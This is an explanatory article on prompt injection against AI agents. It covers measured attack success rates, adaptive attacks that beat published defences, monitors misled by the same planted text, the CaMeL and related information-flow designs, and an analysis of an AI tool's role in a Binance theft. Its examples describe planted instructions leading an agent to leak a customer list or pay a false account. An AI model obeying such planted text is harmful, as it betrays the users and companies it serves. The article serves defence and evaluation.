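The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. By the 3/n rule, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic tested an earlier model, Opus 4.8, by having professional attackers work on 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. The Opus 5 test appears to use the same set, which would make it much more demanding than replaying old attacks.

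In a broader test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, as it would for an agent.

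A success rate means little without the number of attempts. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others.

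The type of task matters just as much. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% for 200 attempts. Newer models have made these figures out of date, but a buyer should still ask for results from tests with the tools the agent will use, covering both single and repeated attempts.

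### Three defences with robotic counterparts

Agents have the same three broad defences as robots.

| Defence | In a robot | In a software agent | Common weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train the model to resist | Training on altered images | Training on planted instructions | Attacks unlike those in training |
| Monitor for contradictions | Comparing sensors, or successive readings | Checking incoming text and tool calls | A monitor that relies on the same false input |
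| Limit the consequences | Boundaries, tethers, weak motors | Few permissions, rules on where data may go | Limits that are wrong, or so tight that little work gets done |

Training probably explains part of the recent improvement, but more training data does not always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large set of attacks can be mostly one attack repeated.

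Defences can also look strong because nobody has tried hard to break them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by the user to get round the model's rules). Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

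Two of the defences emphasise the user's request, either by marking trusted text or by repeating the request after the untrusted text. They stopped about 99% of a standard set of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. PercepGuard, the drone-tracking check, failed in much the same way.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power. They compare this with cryptography, where a defence counts as secure only if breaking it would take more computing than anyone has. That is the right standard for judging a defence, although an ordinary criminal may give up sooner. The team tested each defence separately in 2025, so the results do not show how well a newer model with several defences would hold up.

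People found attacks that automated methods missed. More than 500 took part in the team's online contest, and together they succeeded in every scenario. Developers and governments have since joined in such testing. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes co-wrote a report on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

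Monitoring adds a second chance to stop an attack. VentureBeat reports that in coding tasks, added safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts on Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, a reduction of about 70%. In the screen-based tests of Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a reduction of only about a quarter. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that monitoring also protects less well against repeated attempts.

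If the monitor is also a language model and reads the same document as the agent, the planted text may mislead both. The drone's boundary monitor had the same flaw because it used the drone's false position. David C recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones, because attackers usually need several tries to get an attack right. For example, a sudden run of refused requests for the customer list is a warning sign regardless of the document's contents.

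### CaMeL, step by step

The remaining defence is to limit what untrusted text can cause, even if a model treats that text as true. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does this by using separate models for planning and reading. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains the design, and *SPA* (2026) describes the labels the design attaches to data.

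1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from the email, a second, quarantined model reads the email and returns only the requested values. It cannot use any tools.
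4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may receive it.
5. Before a tool acts, the interpreter checks the labels against that tool's policy. The payment policy might accept an account number only from the company's own supplier records.

A sentence in the email asking for the customer list now has no effect, because the planning model never reads it and the program contains no step that would send the list. A false account number is harder to stop. The program needs an account number, and the quarantined model may return the false one, in which case only the payment policy prevents the loss.

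CaMeL therefore resembles runtime assurance in a robot. Neither requires a learned model to recognise the attack, but both depend on somebody having written the right rules. CaMeL needs a policy for each tool, so a company with 50 tools needs 50 policies. *SPA* points out that CaMeL's guarantee holds only if each policy is correct and complete.

Garby and colleagues describe CaMeL's results as strong on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection. But in AgentDojo's banking tasks, switching on the policy checks halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes. Without those checks, the separation of the two models still prevents planted text from changing the plan, but nothing blocks the false account number.

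They also point out that CaMeL has no mathematical proof of security comparable to their own, and that information can leak through parts of the system its labels do not follow. Their alternative, LLMbda, comes with computer-checked proofs about how labelled data can flow. With its checks always on, an agent built in LLMbda completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, or about 0.15%. The developers of a rival system made this comparison on one set of tasks, but it suggests that the approach can work without the halving.

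Part of that loss comes from how labels spread. Once an agent has read untrusted text, a strict system labels everything the agent produces afterwards as untrusted, which stalls later steps. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that reads such text in a separate branch and returns only answers in a fixed format to the main task. Its utility, a measure of how much work still gets done, was between 64.2% and 91%, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. By the 3/n rule, the true success rate for attacks and policies like those tested could be up to 0.23%.

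A company can apply the same idea without new software. David C repeats a rule of thumb from an online discussion that while a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An agent should not be able to make payments while it reads email from strangers. Lee suggests separating permission to view records from permission to change them, and permission to draft a message from permission to send it. The agent that summarised the supplier's document didn't need the customer list or the ability to send email.

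### Where the comparison breaks down

A robot's designer can check sensor readings against the laws of physics. A pedestrian cannot run at 200 km/h, and a drone cannot move 40 metres sideways in a tenth of a second. A different kind of sensor may also reveal that a reading is false. A software agent has no such physical limits to check a document's contents against. It can compare an invoice with a purchase order, or an account number with the one on file, but this helps only if the attacker cannot edit those records too.

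Attacking a robot usually requires being near it or, for satellite spoofing, running a transmitter. An attacker can email a malicious instruction to a million software agents from anywhere at almost no cost, while putting stickers on a million stop signs would be expensive. If the instruction worked on one agent in 10,000, it would redirect 100 of them.

Copying a hostile sentence leaves evidence, however, because the sentence stays in the mailbox, where an investigator can read it and search for it in every other mailbox. A false satellite signal is gone once the transmitter stops, unless the receiver recorded it.

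A moving car has to respond within seconds, but a company using a software agent can hold a payment for an hour, keep an email as a draft or restore a deleted file from a backup, and a short delay seldom hurts anyone. False alarms therefore do less harm, so the agent's owner can use a more sensitive monitor than a robotaxi company could.

Having a person approve every action would waste that advantage. *APPA* warns that mandatory approvals make an agent less useful and cause approval fatigue. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, a malicious request arrives about every 50 days. By then, the person approving them will probably have stopped reading closely. It makes more sense to require approval only for irreversible actions.

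The approval screen also has to show what the tool will actually do, including details such as the full account number and the amount. If it shows the agent's summary instead, the person approving is like a drone operator whose screen displays the drone's false estimate of its position.

Some of the burden may shift to the models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than other recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse. That tendency is useful, but it is not a limit enforced by other software. This matters because a leaked customer list cannot be recalled, and a cryptocurrency transfer usually cannot be reversed.

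Robots that run on vision-language models can follow a misleading sign, just as a software agent can follow an instruction planted in the text it reads. The robot may then cause a collision, which can't be undone.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) says the breach began in June. According to Constantin's summary in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026), Binance's report mentions a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool.

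The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports that the attackers had compromised the computers of two software engineers and eventually used a third engineer's computer to take the money. On 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools "as part of reaching two more engineers' computers", according to Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore. Segal said that the other steps were conventional, including a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and that none of them needed an AI model.

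None of this shows that the theft involved prompt injection. The attackers may have planted text that the tool read and followed, or they may have logged in as an engineer and told the tool what to do. The second would be a case of forged commands rather than false inputs. The public account does not specify which happened, whether the tool acted on its own like an agent, or whether the attackers could have reached the two computers without the tool.

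Segal calls this the first large incident in which public information gives reason to ask what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. The reported facts support this claim better than the broader one that "AI hacked Binance". Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so it stands to gain from concern about fake interviews.

The missing detail matters for prevention. Stronger login checks would help against an impostor but not against planted text. Training the model to ignore planted text would not stop someone logged in as an engineer. Restricting which computers the tool could reach would have limited the damage in either case. To find out which case it was, investigators would need logs of who was logged in, what the tool read and which commands it ran.
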